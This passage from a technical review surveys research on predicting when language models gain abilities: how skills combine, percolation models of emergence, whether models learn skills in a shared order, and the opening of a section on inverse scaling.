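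GPT-4's scores also fit the product rule fairly well. On four-skill questions it earned 88% of the points for individual skills. If skills succeeded independently, it would have shown all four 60% of the time, and it did so 55% of the time. With six skills, the rule predicted 35% and the result was 29%. However, the 88% was measured on questions that combine skills. A forecaster with only single-skill tests would have to assume that the model uses each skill as well in combination as alone.

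### When the parts do not combine

That assumption often fails. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B on about 4,000 texts that each showed one skill. The model's score on single literary and rhetorical skills rose from 52% to 87%. The product rule predicts 76% for pairs of these skills, but the model scored 15%, slightly below its 17% before training. Adding texts that combined two skills raised the pair score to 50%. Training on combinations also helped with skills from other categories that had not appeared in the combined texts. Success on three such skills rose from 4% to 37% when the training texts combined up to three skills. The researchers concluded that the model had learned something general about combining skills, and noted that Arora and Goyal's theory does not cover this finding.

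Other experiments also suggest that training on combinations of skills matters. *When Skills Fail to Compose (2026)* adds new skills to frozen language models as small blocks of learned input. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, for example, and another swaps neighbouring digits. The models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, could apply two such skills in two separate calls 88% to 100% of the time on average, but in a single call they got at most 7.6% right. The new skills did combine well with operations that had appeared alongside them in training. *Skill Neologisms (2026)* uses a similar method, and its 3-billion-parameter model combined two separately learned logical skills with high accuracy. The model's training examples had often combined each of these skills with other skills, but never the two together.

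Larger models are better at combining steps that they can do separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested tasks with two steps, such as going from a book to its author and from the author to a year of birth. Among questions where a Llama 3 model got both steps right separately, the share it got wrong when the steps were combined fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it did not improve between 70 billion and the instruction-tuned 405-billion model. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better, with a share of 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o. On *AgentCoMa* (2025), which combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one, the gap between doing the steps separately and doing them together averaged 29% and was as large for reasoning models as for other models.

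The gap remains in more recent models. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs*, chained two to ten questions from different domains, so that each depended on the answer before it. Compared with questions that used one skill throughout, average accuracy per question fell from 75.0% to 70.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 72.8% to 68.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 28.4% to 15.8% for the small open model Qwen3-4B. If errors were independent, the drop for Claude Opus 4.7 would lower its chance of getting five questions in a row right from 24% to 18%.

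Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, report a larger effect on mathematics problems. Excluding apparent grading errors, six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters solved every tested step of a problem separately but failed the whole on 24% to 37% of problems, even with the steps and their answers in the prompt. However, the researchers had selected problems on which one small model showed this pattern. They also did not test the final step, which combines the results, by itself, so some of the failures could come from a missing skill in that step.

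Models sometimes fail multi-step questions because they are weak at one of the steps. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on questions about dates and times. The models' accuracy at putting events in order was between 2% and 14% even when this was the only step. This weakness is enough to explain failures on longer questions that include the step, without a theory of how skills combine.

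### Are the combinations random?

Arora and Goyal's results for sets of skills depend most heavily on the assumption that each piece of text requires a random set of skills. If a model fails on only 5% of pieces that each require eight randomly chosen skills, it already handles most random combinations of eight. The theory assumes that ordinary text requires such combinations and that scaling lowers the loss on that text, but it doesn't explain how a network learns to combine skills.

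Real text is probably less varied. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the frequencies of complex skill combinations as a power law with a long tail, and groups skills by how often they occur together. For example, legal vocabulary often occurs with careful argument but seldom with juggling instructions. A model could then reach a low loss by mastering the common combinations, and that loss would be weak evidence of how well it handles the rare ones.

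Another weakness of the gluing step is that the two skills in a pair may come from different halves of a glued piece, so success on two unrelated passages can count as competence at the pair. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a model can pass the result of one skill to another, which models had trouble doing in the digit and book-author experiments.

Later theories change some of these assumptions. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus (2024)* arranges skills in levels, where a neural network learns a skill only after its prerequisites and can combine two skills only if they occur together often enough in the training data. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners (2024)* still assumes that skills are learned independently, but studies when they join into one large connected network, which is a percolation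 problem.

### Forecasting a particular combination

Forecasting with the theorem requires knowing the excess loss, and therefore the floor. Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can calculate the floor from text alone, because it depends on how predictable human writing is to humans. Fitted values are unreliable too. The quanta law's fitted floor fell to practically zero when some training runs were removed.

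The forecaster would also need to know the loss on the relevant kind of text. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as news, mathematics and code, but state that their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one. The loss on a rare kind of text could fall much more slowly or much faster than the average loss.

A forecaster can use the product rule if they can list the skills a task needs and measure each one in smaller models. They then extrapolate the separate scores and multiply them. This predicts too early a date for tasks where the parts combine poorly, and the experiments on fine-tuning and frozen models show that the error can be large. The forecast must also specify whether the model may write out intermediate results, because combining the same two digit skills failed in one call but worked in two.

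The theorem supports a rough order, in which larger sets of skills need a lower loss. But in the worked example, its guarantee covers only 80% of pairs. A list of 10,000 skills contains about 50 million pairs, so the guarantee leaves out up to 10 million. A safety team might care about one pair, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing the code that exploits it. The theorem doesn't show whether the guarantee covers that pair, or what loss a model would need to reach to combine the two skills.

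## Percolation models of emergence

Percolation theory describes mathematically how separate pieces join into a connected whole as random links are added. It interests people who study emergence because the connected whole appears at a definite density of links, which can be calculated in advance.

### The giant component

A simple percolation model has 1,000 entities, such as people and objects, and 100 properties, such as "tall" and "rings". Each link joins an entity to a property, so there are 100,000 possible links, and each exists independently with probability *p*. When *p* is tiny, the links form scattered clusters of a few nodes each. Once *p* passes a certain value, called the percolation threshold, many of these clusters merge into a giant component that holds a sizeable share of all the nodes.

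To find the threshold, follow a link to a property and count the ways onward. The property has *p* × 999 other links on average, and each leads to an entity with *p* × 99 further links on average. Every two steps therefore multiply the number of paths by *p*² × 999 × 99. If this product is below 1, the paths soon run out and the cluster stays small. If it is above 1, the cluster keeps growing until it takes in much of the graph. With |*E*| entities and |*K*| properties, the threshold is

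$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(|E|-1)(|K|-1)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}}$$

The threshold for this graph is 318 of the 100,000 possible links, or 316 with the approximation. At the threshold, about 73% of the entities still have no link. With 10% more links, a randomly chosen entity and a randomly chosen property both belong to the giant component in roughly 2% of cases. With twice the threshold number, this rises to about 42%, although fewer than 1% of pairs have a direct link.

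Lubana and colleagues reach the same threshold through a more general calculation, in which nodes can differ in their number of possible links, *k*:

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r_E\, r_K}}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{average of } k(k-1)}{\text{average of } k}$$

The averages run over entities for *r*ₑ and over properties for *r*ₖ. Each *r* is the average number of further possible links at a node reached by following a link. If every link is possible, *r* is 99 for entities and 999 for properties, and the formula gives the value above. The calculation ignores closed loops, which are rare while clusters are small. By the same formula, the threshold falls if a few nodes have far more possible links than the rest, because those nodes dominate the averages of *k*(*k* − 1).

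### An artificial language

Lubana's team used such a graph to model how a network generalises from pairs it has seen to pairs it hasn't. Suppose the training text includes statements that a man walks, that a man is stoic and that a lawyer walks. The chain from "lawyer" to "walks" to "man" to "stoic" suggests that a lawyer can be stoic, even though that statement never appears in the text. If the text describes only telephones as ringing, no chain leads from "lawyer" to "rings". Once a giant component forms, chains like the first one join a large share of all pairs, and a network that follows them could generalise from sparse evidence.

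To test this, the researchers invented a language. A grammar produces a sequence of word types, such as adjective, subject, linking verb and descriptor, and a program then fills in the words, which are codes such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496". Type constraints limit which words can go together, much as English speakers don't say that a telephone walked. The main version of the language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten non-overlapping classes, and an entity can have only properties of its own class. Training sentences use only 15% of the valid entity-property pairs.

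A two-layer transformer learned three tasks on this language. In 80% of the training examples it had to write any valid sentence, in 10% it had to put scrambled words back in order, and in 10% it had to write a sentence containing given words. Every training step used 128 new sentences.

The network learned in three phases. It wrote grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling and at using given words. Its accuracy on sentences that describe a property, such as "the fire was large", stayed slightly above 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. This accuracy began to climb at around 10,000 steps and eventually reached 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network which had only memorised pairs would have scored about 15% when the climb began,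 and 20% at best. The network must therefore have inferred pairs it had never seen. Accuracy on single tokens also changed abruptly, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain these jumps.

### A stricter definition

Lubana's team propose calling a capability emergent only if three things happen as scale increases:

- performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the capability;
- several tasks improve this way at the same time;
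- the network learns a structure underlying the data that the capability depends on, and the improvement tracks the learning of that structure.

Most entries in the 2022 catalogue record only a jump on a single benchmark, which satisfies only the first condition. Induction heads come much closer to satisfying all three, since researchers know the mechanism and can watch it form.

The third condition is the useful one for prediction. If several tasks depend on one structure, testing for that structure directly should show when a new training run is about to improve on all of them. Physicists call a measure of such structure an order parameter. For freezing, it can measure how regularly the particles are arranged. In the artificial language, the order parameters were the share of grammatical sentences and the share that obeyed the type constraints. The researchers could compute both because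 they had written the rules. Their definition doesn't say formally what counts as a "structure", and in a large language model, researchers would first have to guess what the structure is.

### Changing the language

The theory predicts how the third phase should shift when the language changes. The number of links at the threshold is proportional to √(|*E*||*K*|), and more training steps produce more links. If the number of entities is fixed, the step at which accuracy on properties starts to rise sharply should therefore grow as the square root of the number of properties.

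Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. The timing of the first two phases did not change, as expected, since neither grammar nor verbs depend on how many descriptive properties exist. When the network wrote its own sentences, the time at which its accuracy on properties began to rise sharply scaled roughly with the square root of the number of properties, so the rise came about 1.6 times as late with 38,800 properties as with 14,800.

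The take-off in unscrambling descriptive sentences shifted differently, scaling as the number of properties to the power 1.5, which delayed it by a factor of about 4.2. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, that exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for the property check stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation, but suspect that learning to unscramble interacts with the complexity of the language. The theory therefore predicted the shift for the structure itself but not for a task that uses it, and evaluators usually want to forecast performance on the task.

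Even the successful prediction was tested only roughly. The researchers found the exponents mainly by dividing the number of steps by various powers and checking which one made the curves line up, and they varied the number of properties by a factor of only 2.6. The square root also holds only if the network can follow chains of any length. If it can follow only chains of three links, a typical pair becomes reachable when the number of links is about (|*E*||*K*|) to the power 2/3, and the expected delay is a factor of 1.9 instead of 1.6. These two factors are hard to tell apart by lining up curves.

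The theory does not predict the step at which the take-off happens, either. Each class is a separate graph of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, with a threshold of about 400 links. Roughly a quarter of the training sentences describe a property, so each class gets about three such sentences per step and should pass its threshold after some 130 steps. The network took around 10,000. If the network had to see a pair four times before the link counted, the figure Lubana's team use in their estimate of memorisation, the threshold would move to about 7,000 steps. But the delay would then grow almost in proportion to the number of properties, not as the square root. A forecaster would need to observe one take-off before they could estimate how far a change in the language would move it.

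### Percolation in the data

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) applies percolation to the data rather than to what the network has learned. Brill treats every possible input as a point on a high-dimensional grid and links two neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. A cluster is then a region where one function is enough, and a model that writes both sonnets and Python needs different functions for different clusters. Brill treats the links as random, arguing that the way people encode inputs has little to do with the structure of the world those inputs describe.

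The density of links determines which of two theories of scaling applies. Near or below the threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law up to some limit. Each cluster corresponds to a quantum in the quantization model, and the loss falls as the network learns more clusters. Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and the network has to approximate a single function over a smooth surface, or manifold.

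Sharma and Kaplan (2020) had already explained scaling laws in this second way in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. If a network covers a surface of *D* dimensions with *N* small patches, halving their width takes 2 to the power *D* times as many patches, so the loss should fall roughly as *N* to the power −4/*D*. If this fully explained the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team measured on text, the surface would have about 53 dimensions.

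For separate clusters, Brill derives the exponent *α* that the quantization model leaves free. In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size *s* at the threshold falls as *s* to the power −5/2, and Brill concludes that *α* = 1. The conclusion depends on how one ranks the clusters. Brill ranks them by the share of grid points in clusters of size *s* or larger, which falls as *s* to the power −1/2, so the *k*-th cluster has a size proportional to *k* to the power −2. Ranking them by the number of clusters of size *s* or larger, which falls as *s* to the power −3/2, gives sizes proportional to *k* to the power −2/3, which shrink too slowly for *α* to be positive.

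Brill's experiment supports the scaling formulas for data with *α* = 1, but not the claim that real data have *α* = 1. Brill grew each simulated cluster outwards from a starting point, which makes large clusters as common as in the first ranking. Over 50 random datasets, a method that predicts each point from its nearest known neighbour closely followed the predicted scaling curves. The method was not a neural network, and it was given the cluster and distances for every point. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026) does train neural networks on simulated clusters, and tests whether the variables that generated the data can be recovered from the networks' internal activity.

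With *α* = 1, the loss should fall as a power law in the amount of data with an exponent of 0.5, but Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla results gave 0.37. Brill takes the gap to mean that language models could still learn more efficiently from data. That may be right, but on this reading a measured exponent below the prediction can't count against the theory. For model size, the predicted exponent is 1 if a network's capacity grows with its parameter count and about 0.39 if it grows with its width. The refit gave 0.35, so whether the prediction fits depends on how capacity grows with model size, which Brill leaves open.

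Brill's percolation model predicts few jumps. A network learns many clusters in parallel, each one gradually, so performance may improve smoothly even on a problem that depends on a single cluster. A larger network does not push the data across the percolation threshold, because the density of links is a property of the data. The model is therefore more informative about the overall loss curve than about when a particular ability will appear.

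### A skill graph for reasoning

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses a giant component to model what a language model can do when it reasons step by step. It treats reasoning as a walk over a graph of skills. A task needs certain skills in a fixed order, and at each step the model has some chance of choosing the right next skill and applying it correctly. A failed step takes time but doesn't undo earlier progress. If that chance is 20% and the task needs five skills, the walk takes 25 steps on average. The model finishes within five steps 0.03% of the time, within 25 steps 58% of the time and within 50 steps 98% of the time.

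Training determines which skills the walk can use. Building on a 2024 theory by two of the three researchers, in which skills sit in levels and depend on prerequisites, the model links two skills at the same level if the network has learned both of them and their prerequisites. A giant component appears at a level when the average skill there has more than one link. With *c* links per skill on average, its share *γ* of the skills satisfies

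$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-c\gamma}$$

At 1.5 links per skill, the giant component holds 58% of the skills, and at three links it holds 94%. A task succeeds only if all its skills are in the component. For a task that needs five skills, the chance that all five are in it rises from about 7% to 74%. The ability to do tasks that need more skills should therefore appear more abruptly as training adds links.

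The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how long the model is allowed to reason. Suppose a smaller model has a 1% chance per step of completing some skill and a larger model has a 2% chance. The difference is barely measurable with one step, but with 100 steps the smaller model succeeds 63% of the time and the larger one 87%.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues chose round values for the graph's parameters by hand rather than fitting the giant component to data. They showed that the resulting curves resemble published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. In both the curves and the results, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the compute spent on reasoning. The model can therefore reproduce the pattern, but many other models could too.

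The researchers fitted a formula to curves showing how many problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The models included Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The formula assumes that problems vary in difficulty and that the model can never solve a certain share of them, and it contains no graph. As a proof of concept, the researchers also used these curves to estimate how well each model chooses its next skill. The estimates looked plausible and were higher for models trained to follow instructions, but they depend on the assumed mix of difficulties, and the researchers left a thorough robustness check to later work.

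### Entities, properties and links in web text

For the artificial language, a toy model predicted how the emergence point would move. This was possible because the researchers had built the graph, so they knew the number of entities and properties, which pairs were valid and how fast training revealed those pairs.

In web text, the natural candidates for entities are things people write about, such as animals, companies or software libraries. Properties would be what people say about them, and a link would be a sentence that connects an entity to a property. One could count such links for a narrow subject, but it is much less clear what to count for three-digit addition, where the network has to learn a procedure rather than which words belong together.

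Real categories also overlap. In Lubana's language, no property belongs to two classes, so any chain of links stays inside one class and connects a valid pair. In English, boxes, rain and accents can all be heavy. A chain can therefore lead from "box" to "heavy" to "accent" to "French", and a network that accepted every pair connected by a chain would accept almost any pair. The outcome in ordinary text probably depends on whether links are denser inside a category than between categories. Lubana and colleagues note that the threshold for detecting groups in such a graph scales the same way as the percolation threshold, but using it requires two densities instead of one.

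The calculation is harder still because links are unevenly distributed. A few entities, such as large countries, have links to an enormous number of properties, while most have very few. By the general formula, such hubs lower the threshold, and if the distribution is uneven enough, the threshold approaches zero as the graph grows. A giant component would then exist even in a small corpus, so there would be no sudden jump as the corpus grew.

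Brill argues that language probably lies below the percolation threshold, citing *On the Universal Structure of Human Lexical Semantics* (Youn, Sutton and colleagues, 2016), which found nearly disconnected clusters of related concepts across many languages. That study concerns word meanings and doesn't show which inputs a network can handle with the same rule. Brill leaves the search for percolation clusters in natural data to future work. Lubana's team also leave language models as an open question, and suggest starting with Pythia's saved checkpoints and abilities that involve combining known facts in new ways. Such a test would have to define the entities, properties and links from the training text before checking when the ability appeared.

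## Whether different models learn skills in the same order

Percolation and the quantization model could help predict when a skill appears, but only from features of the training text that nobody yet knows how to measure. Comparing models avoids that problem. If all language models learn skills in the same order, we can use the order in which one model learned them to predict the order for the next, whatever the reason for it.

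### Skills that depend on other skills

In the quantization model, networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and having one skill doesn't make another easier to learn. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) lists this independence among the model's main limitations and introduces a parity task in which skills aren't independent. As in multitask sparse parity, each control bit selects a few secret positions in a random string. In the new task, compositional multitask sparse parity, several control bits can be on at once, and the label is the parity of all the positions they select. No two control bits select the same position. An example is "atomic" if one control bit is on and "composite" if several are.

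The main experiment used strings of 64 bits and four control bits, each with its own four secret positions in the string. An atomic task has one control bit on and is a parity of 4 bits, while the composite task has all four on and is a parity of 16 bits. There are about 640,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks trained on equal numbers of examples of the four atomic tasks and the composite task learned the atomic tasks first, and 27 of 40 also learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it in that many.

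Frequency alone doesn't explain the order. It would have led the second group to learn the composite sooner, because the composite made up all of their examples instead of a fifth. The likely explanation is that a network with two hidden layers can compute the four small parities in the first layer and combine the results in the second, so it never has to find 16 positions at once. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite in only 19 of 40 runs and took much longer. They still did better than the networks that saw no atomic examples, so those examples must help in some other way too. The researchers call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad corpus of text.

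### Domino learning

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, observed that networks often learn skills in sequence, with each skill starting to improve rapidly just as the previous one is complete. This can happen even when the skills are unrelated. They trained a small network on two independent parities, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer parity took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long.

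The cause is Adam, the optimiser they used. In signed gradient descent, an extreme relative of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount at each step and the gradient determines only the direction. Until the model has learned the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. After that, the rare skill's gradient determines them, and the weights move just as fast as before.

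Liu, Liu and colleagues summarise this as competition for a fixed amount of movement:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{B_i\,p_i\,u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j + N_0}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the part of skill *i* that the network has not learned, *p*ᵢ is the skill's frequency, *η* sets the overall speed and *N*₀ is the movement wasted on noise. *B*ᵢ is 1 for an independent skill. For a skill with prerequisites, it should stay near 0 until the network has learned them. If *N*₀ is 0 and there are two independent skills, one ten times as frequent as the other, the more frequent skill starts with 91% of the movement.

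If frequencies fall steeply enough, each skill takes the same time to learn once its turn comes, so its arrival time is proportional to its position in the order. In the earlier example with *α* = 0.34, a skill ten times rarer needed ten times as much training text under the quantization model, but it needs only 5.6 times as much under the domino rule. The domino rule also makes the loss fall with the same exponent for data as for parameters. Epoch's refit of the Chinchilla results found nearly equal exponents, which fits the domino rule better than the quantization model. Liu, Liu and colleagues don't claim that the domino model fully describes scaling, and on multitask sparse parity the exponents from their best optimiser settings tended to lie between the two predictions. The optimiser could therefore make two runs learn a given skill at quite different times, even if both learn skills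 in the same order set by frequency.

Prerequisites can change the order in which a network learns skills. In another experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons was trained on three parities of a 32-bit string at once, those of bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4. It began to learn the third right after it had mastered the first two. To test whether the third came last only because four-bit parities are harder than two-bit ones, the researchers replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but shares no bits with the first two. The network learned this parity much later than it had learned the parity of bits 1 to 4, so it must have used the two small parities to learn the original four-bit one.

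The equation reproduces this behaviour, and skills can appear in an order that could not be predicted from their frequency alone. In one simulation, skill 2 requires skill 1, and skill 3 requires skill 2. Skill 3 is the most frequent and skill 1 the least, yet they are learned in the order 1, 2, 3. Such a simulation requires the frequency of every skill and a full list of prerequisites. A forecaster would need to infer the prerequisites from learning curves, which *Physics of Skill Learning* describes as extremely challenging and leaves as an open problem.

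Knowing which skills depend on which may not be enough to predict the order in which a model learns them. Minniti and colleagues built parity tasks in which a "child" task's answer depends on the answer to a "parent" task. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, networks learned the parents first. When they appeared five times as often, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route. Only the mixture of tasks had changed, though the researchers ran just three seeds.

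For unrelated parities of equal difficulty, frequency predicted the order in which they were learned fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between being more frequent and being learned earlier. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Language models train on different mixtures of text, so on this evidence they could easily learn the same skills in different orders.

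### The implicit curriculum study

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether different models learn skills in the same order, using ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. These were four Pythia models, three OLMo-2 models, one OLMo-3 model, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. They hypothesize that pretraining follows an "implicit curriculum", in which skills appear in a stable order and simple ones precede the combinations built from them, even though nobody arranges the training text that way.

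The researchers wrote 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include copying a string, capitalizing a letter, forming a plural, naming a country's capital and doing a two-step sum. The 38 composite ones chain simple operations. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires changing the verb form and capitalizing it, and turning "hola" into "olleh" requires translating the word and reversing it. An answer counted only if it matched exactly. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training, and recorded the first checkpoint at which accuracy on each task passed 80%.

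The models learned skills in similar orders. Over all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, which means very roughly that two models agree four times in five on which of two randomly chosen tasks came first. The lowest correlation was 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, and the highest was 0.93, between large models of the OLMo families. Amber and Crystal had a correlation of 0.87 even though they trained on very different mixtures, one mostly natural language and the other with much more code. All the models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early. Changes of case and word form came next, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally many harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic.

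Some of this agreement may be an artefact. If a model never passed 80% on a task, the researchers ranked that task as tied for last. Word-reversal tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training, so two models' rankings could agree on them without the models having learned anything in the same order. Some tests also had only 10 to 20 questions, few enough for a model to pass 80% once by luck. This second problem looks minor, because the average correlation among nine of the models was still 0.79 when a model had to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row.

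The definition of "learned" matters much more. With a fixed threshold of 50% accuracy, the average correlation among the nine models was 0.86. When the researchers instead recorded when a model reached half of its own best score on each task, the average fell to 0.53, and one pair's correlation was only 0.09. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but they also put easy tasks early and hard tasks late in every model. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect a shared ranking of difficulty, while the times at which the models' scores start to improve are less similar.

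In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts, though sometimes at the same checkpoint. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three before both. Those three all involved giving a first letter. The researchers tested that skill alone on whole sentences such as "the cat went up the tree" but used single words in the composite tests, so the supposedly simpler task may have been the harder one. The network may not need the skills that the researchers listed as prerequisites, and they state that the list reflects how they designed the tasks.

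### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried to predict a model's learning curve on a composite task from its internal activity. For each task, they gave the model prompts with worked examples and recorded the activity in one layer just before the answer. (For one model they used the output of selected attention heads.) The average over the prompts that the model answered correctly is called the task's function vector. The researchers then hid the learning curve of one composite task at a time and estimated it from the others:

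$$\hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t)$$

*a*ⱼ(*t*) is the model's accuracy on task *j* at training step *t*. The weight *w*ⱼ depends mainly on how close task *j*'s function vector is to the hidden task's.

They repeated this for 26 composite tasks in nine models. The average *R*² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. For translating French words into English capitals in OLMo-2 7B, it was 0.99, with an average error of about two percentage points. *R*² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong height. The smallest Pythia model had an *R*² of 0.68 and an average error of nearly 20 points.

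Shape and height differed even more clearly when the researchers used only simple tasks for the estimate. For OLMo-2 13B, *R*² rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, while the average error grew from 10 to 24 points. The error grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average. The learning curves of composite tasks evidently share something that the curves of their parts lack, which fits other evidence that models can have the parts of a skill without being able to combine them.

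This method can't forecast a skill that a model lacks. It builds the function vector only from correct answers, so the model must already answer some of the hidden task's prompts correctly. It also requires the model's accuracy on the other tasks at every step it estimates. It therefore reconstructs a learning curve after the fact. This is still interesting because it links a skill's timing to how the network represents it, but a safety team would want the estimate before the skill appears.

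### Shared phases with different timing

*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tracked performance on English grammar tests during training and found that different models learn grammatical phenomena in a consistent order. Models with different designs learned at different speeds, so comparing them at the same point in training would have been misleading.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) found the same combination in word prediction generally. The researchers compared the probabilities from more than 1,400 checkpoints with three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words in a large corpus, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. Every model passed through three phases. First, its predictions moved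 towards overall word frequency. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of five-word sequences rose. Finally, both levelled off. This held for models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two training datasets, and for two non-transformer designs, though the researchers tested those designs only at small sizes.

The timing of the phases followed no simple pattern. Larger Pythia models generally entered them earlier than smaller ones, while larger GPT-2 models entered them later. Counting tokens instead of steps didn't explain the differences, because Pythia saw about four times as many tokens per step as the models trained on the other dataset and still generally needed more steps. The phases also describe word statistics, which are only distantly related to skills such as arithmetic. The largest Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the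 last phase, when the three rules explained their predictions least well.

Two other studies find a rough progression towards harder material. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), a model trained on a mixture of text learned to predict code later, on average, than any other kind of text, and learned tokens later if they needed a longer context. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested the 12-billion-parameter Pythia on skills from the American school curriculum. Early in training, the model did best on kindergarten sums, and then on first-grade word problems as well. About halfway through, it became proficient at squares and cubes, a sixth-grade skill. By the end of training, it scored at least 30% on only seven skills, so school order is at best a loose guide.

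### How much varies from seed to seed

Most of these comparisons use one training run per model, and two runs of the same recipe can differ. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. All of them began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and made most of their improvement by step 100,000. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers in final accuracy, both at the largest size.

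Two runs can have almost the same average score while knowing different things. By the end of training, agreement between two seeds of the same size on individual questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, that would mean giving the same answer to about five questions in eight. A shared order of broad skills therefore doesn't imply a shared order of facts. The seed can matter more for a skill near its threshold. Zhao and colleagues could produce either a sudden jump or smooth improvement by choosing which seeds of their addition models to follow across sizes.

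Van der Wal and colleagues looked for problems within each run by sorting its checkpoints into five stages, using statistics of the weights. Most runs passed through the stages in order, but the average step at which they left the first stage ranged from about 2,000 for the 160-million-parameter models to about 18,000 for the 410-million-parameter models, which varied widely between seeds. The two outlier runs left the normal sequence long before their scores fell. Even so, reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

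### Using the order to predict

If several models learned to translate single words well before they learned two-step sums, a new model trained in a similar way will probably do the same. Liu, Sun and colleagues suggest monitoring new training runs for skills that appear earlier or later than expected. Predictions of the order are much more reliable for tasks that are far apart in it than for neighbours. They are also more reliable when the new training text contains the same simple skills, since removing those skills kept the parity networks from learning the composite task at all.

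The order in which skills appear doesn't predict when a model will learn each one, because the amount of training needed for a given skill differs between models, even where the order is the same. The order is also known only coarsely. The checkpoints in the implicit curriculum study were roughly 20 billion tokens apart or more, while van der Wal and colleagues found that models acquire much of their basic linguistic knowledge between about 2 and 20 billion tokens. Skills learned in that window would mostly look simultaneous.

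The most serious limit for safety purposes is the choice of tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for a model with a billion parameters to learn eventually, because a task that no model learns can't be placed in the order. A shared order can therefore show that a new model is likely to repeat its predecessors' early progress, but it doesn't show where a skill that none of them acquired would fall, and the parts of that skill may all have appeared long ago.

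## Tasks on which larger models do worse

Scores on some tests fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. This is unexpected if models learn skills in a shared order, because a larger model should then be able to do everything a smaller one can, and more. Inverse scaling is also a problem for forecasting, because extending a falling curve can be as misleading as extending a flat one.

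### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 a group of researchers ran a public contest to collect tasks on which larger models do worse, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports the results. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of GPT-3's scores at several sizes. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid contractors to answer a sample of each winning task, since anyone could produce inverse scaling by swapping the "true" and "false" labels on an easy test. The contractors agreed with the submitted answers at least 98% of the time.

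The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mainly because no task demonstrated serious enough consequences in the real world. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four proposed causes:

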